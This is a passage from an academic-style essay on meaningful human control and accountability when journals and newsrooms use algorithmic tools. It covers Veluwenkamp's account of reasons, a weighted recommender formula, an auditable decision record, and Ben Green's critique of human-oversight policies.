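Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that they also leave unclear what kind of reasons they mean. A motivating reason is whatever leads someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If the day will be dry, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

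Later work on meaningful human control often requires systems to follow people's intentions or plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp considers this a mistake, because the theory of responsibility behind meaningful human control is about being able to act on good reasons. A drug addict acts on his desires but lacks control because he cannot act on his good reasons to stop.

This matters for any tool that learns from editors' decisions. If an editor used to turn down papers from little-known universities, a tool that did the same would follow her motivating reasons faithfully. It would fail on Veluwenkamp's reading, since an author's university is not a good reason to reject a paper. He seems to be right, because a tool that copies more of her prejudices should not count as being under better control.

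His second argument challenges some proponents' claim that the people whose reasons a system tracks are the ones responsible for what it does. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, no normative reason belongs to one person more than another. On these theories, if a paper is sound, the editor, the publisher and the vendor all have the same reason to get it reviewed. A tool that responded perfectly to the paper's soundness would not be following any one person's reasons in particular, so we could not work out from its behaviour who was responsible for it.

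People who reject those theories can resist the argument. An editor who has promised an author a full reading seems to have a reason that her colleagues do not. But even in ordinary ethics, people share many reasons, and the soundness of a paper is surely one of them. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking only to judge how well a system behaves, and tracing to determine who is responsible. A publisher that adopts a more accurate tool would therefore still need to name the person who answers for it.

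### Building editorial values into recommenders

If a tool should respond to good reasons, someone has to put those reasons into a form software can use. Researchers have done much of this work on news recommenders. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, argue that developers should build journalistic values into a tool from the start instead of adding them later in response to complaints. One early choice is whether the tool should aim for clicks or for better-informed citizens, though the second is much harder to measure.

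Bastian and colleagues cite a review of 183 papers about values in news recommenders other than accuracy in predicting clicks. Diversity and serendipity are especially important in journalism, but neither has a single definition. For example, a page with stories from ten outlets that all interpret an event the same way has diverse sources but not diverse interpretations. Vrijenhoek and colleagues have proposed measures based on ideas about what diversity should achieve. Kiddle and colleagues suggest aiming for "navigable surprise", a balance between what suits readers and what they would not expect.

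A simple formula shows where the editorial choice lies. Let r be a reader's predicted interest in a story, d how much it differs from what she has already seen, and w the weight on difference. The site shows the story with the highest value of

(1 − w) × r + w × d.

Suppose another football story has r = 0.9 and d = 0.1, while a story about the council's budget has r = 0.5 and d = 0.8. Their scores are equal when 0.9 − 0.8w = 0.5 + 0.3w, which makes w about 0.36. The site shows the football story if w is lower and the budget story if it is higher. Editors can argue about w, set it themselves and record who chose it. They still have to watch the results, because a celebrity story might differ from football as much as the budget story does, and the formula would then give both the same d.

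A language model gives people less control than an explicit ranking formula. Bastian and colleagues note that people can adjust the instructions they give a language model in various ways, but the model remains a black box. They also note that individual journalists have little influence over how their tools are designed unless their organisation gives them a way to provide feedback. There is no agreed list of journalistic values to build in. Bastian and colleagues quote Helberger and colleagues, who think responsible use depends less on such lists than on how an organisation identifies, contests and measures its values.

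### A record that someone else could use

After a mistake, an outsider needs to know what each person did. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that when a newsroom specifies roles early and documents its choices, people can trace a disputed outcome to an editorial decision instead of blaming "the model". A journal could do the same by keeping a short record of each decision.

| Entry | What it would help a third party find out | What people have tried |
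|---|---|---|
| The advice, exactly as the editor saw it | Whether the tool misled her | NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to log reviewers' exchanges with AI assistants |
| The tool's version and threshold, and who set them | Whether the vendor or publisher had changed something | A *JAMA* editor wants authors to report versions of the tools they use |
| The editor's view before she saw the advice | Whether the tool changed her mind | Rosbach and colleagues recorded this for pathologists |
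| Her reasons | Whether she can identify a fault in the paper | Editors already give reasons in some decision letters |
| The time she spent and the time she had | Whether she looked, and whether she could have | Skitka and colleagues tested accountability, but not a journal's time log |
| Overrides, and what happened to the papers | Whether she ever refuses the advice, and whether she is right to | The ICLR trial counted the suggestions that reviewers adopted |

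These trials involved different people and purposes, and no journal appears to have published results from a record with all six entries. It is therefore unknown whether keeping such a record would improve decisions.

The record could still settle much about who is responsible for rejecting the paper. Suppose it shows a score just below the threshold, no opinion from the editor before she saw the tool's recommendation, a reason copied from the tool's comment, and three minutes spent without opening the manuscript. That counts against the editor if she had been told that flags near the threshold were unreliable. If the record instead shows that she first wrote "send to review" and then rejected the paper without giving a new reason, she probably deferred to the tool against her own judgment. If the publisher had raised the threshold the week before, an investigator would ask who approved the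 change and whether anyone tested it. If the vendor had switched models without notice, the complaint would go to the vendor.

Software can store most of the entries automatically, but the editor's first opinion takes up her time. If she gave one on a tenth of the flagged papers, at 20 minutes each, it would take 22 of her 53 hours and leave about three minutes for each of the others. The sample would also have to include some unflagged papers, or she would know that every paper in it had a low score. The publisher should pay for this time separately, because taking it out of her existing hours would increase the over-reliance that the sample is meant to measure.

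Records can also mislead. A manuscript can be open on the editor's screen while she is away, and she can write plausible reasons after she has decided. A log that covers only her conduct would make it easier to blame her for everything, so it also needs to include the hours she was given and the names of the people who chose the threshold. An investigator should still question the people involved, using the log to decide what to ask.

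### Token consultation and closed models

One objection is that publishers can consult people without letting them change anything. Sorrentino and colleagues describe four levels of participation, in which an organisation consults people, includes them, collaborates with them or lets them own the system. Journalists who may only approve or edit a model's output have hardly any influence over how it works. Participation also takes time and expertise, and organisations rarely pay for either, so it can add to people's workload without giving them more power.

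The best reply is to consult people early, pay them for their time and let them decide something. The invented publisher could let a panel of authors and editors set the maximum number of sound papers the journal may lose, and publish its reasons if it overruled them. This consultation would be hard to dismiss as token. It would not satisfy an author who thinks no software should evaluate his work, but he could submit elsewhere before losing several months.

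Another objection is that publishers cannot change a model they do not own. Sorrentino and colleagues use the term "participatory ceiling" for the limit on how far any community can influence a general-purpose model built by someone else.

Even a small publisher can test the tool with altered manuscripts, without seeing inside the model, and can require notice of updates in the contract. Publishers could also negotiate together. Sorrentino and colleagues discuss a proposed Newsroom Tooling Alliance, through which news organisations would jointly set terms for data and functions before the tools become part of their routines. A publisher without access to the model can't be expected to fix it, but is still responsible for relying on it. If a vendor refuses to allow tests or announce updates, the publisher cannot perform its own duties and should not use the tool for rejections.

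### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed tools by giving a false sense of security. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people who operate the tools. A publisher that answers every concern by saying that editors make the final decision is open to the same criticism.

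Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The invented publisher could have carried out the first part with figures it was able to collect. Suppose it had set a limit of 15 sound papers lost per 1,000 submissions. The editor would lose 18 even with the best use of her 53 hours, so the publisher would have known that the plan exceeded the limit before it affected any author. Careful checks on another 132 flags would save about three more papers and take roughly 42 extra hours. The publisher could pay for those hours, find a better tool or keep screening by hand, though it would also need to know how many sound papers its editors lose when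 they screen by hand.

Green expects an institution to know what its checks achieve before it cites them as a reason to trust the tool. A defender of oversight could object that this asks too much, since imperfect checks still save some papers, and 12 saved papers do matter to their authors. But imperfect checks can meet Green's standard if the institution knows how many papers they save. It cannot learn that number from a promise that an editor decides.

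Responsible innovation could legitimise bad tools in the same way. A publisher could run a small trial, hold a consultation, fill in all twelve boxes of the table and then do what it had already planned. Journals also have no electorate that could stop the publisher. A learned society could put the decision to its members, and an editorial board could demand a vote, but a commercial publisher can often replace a board that refuses to approve a tool. Publishing the trial results would at least let authors and rival journals see what the board had approved.
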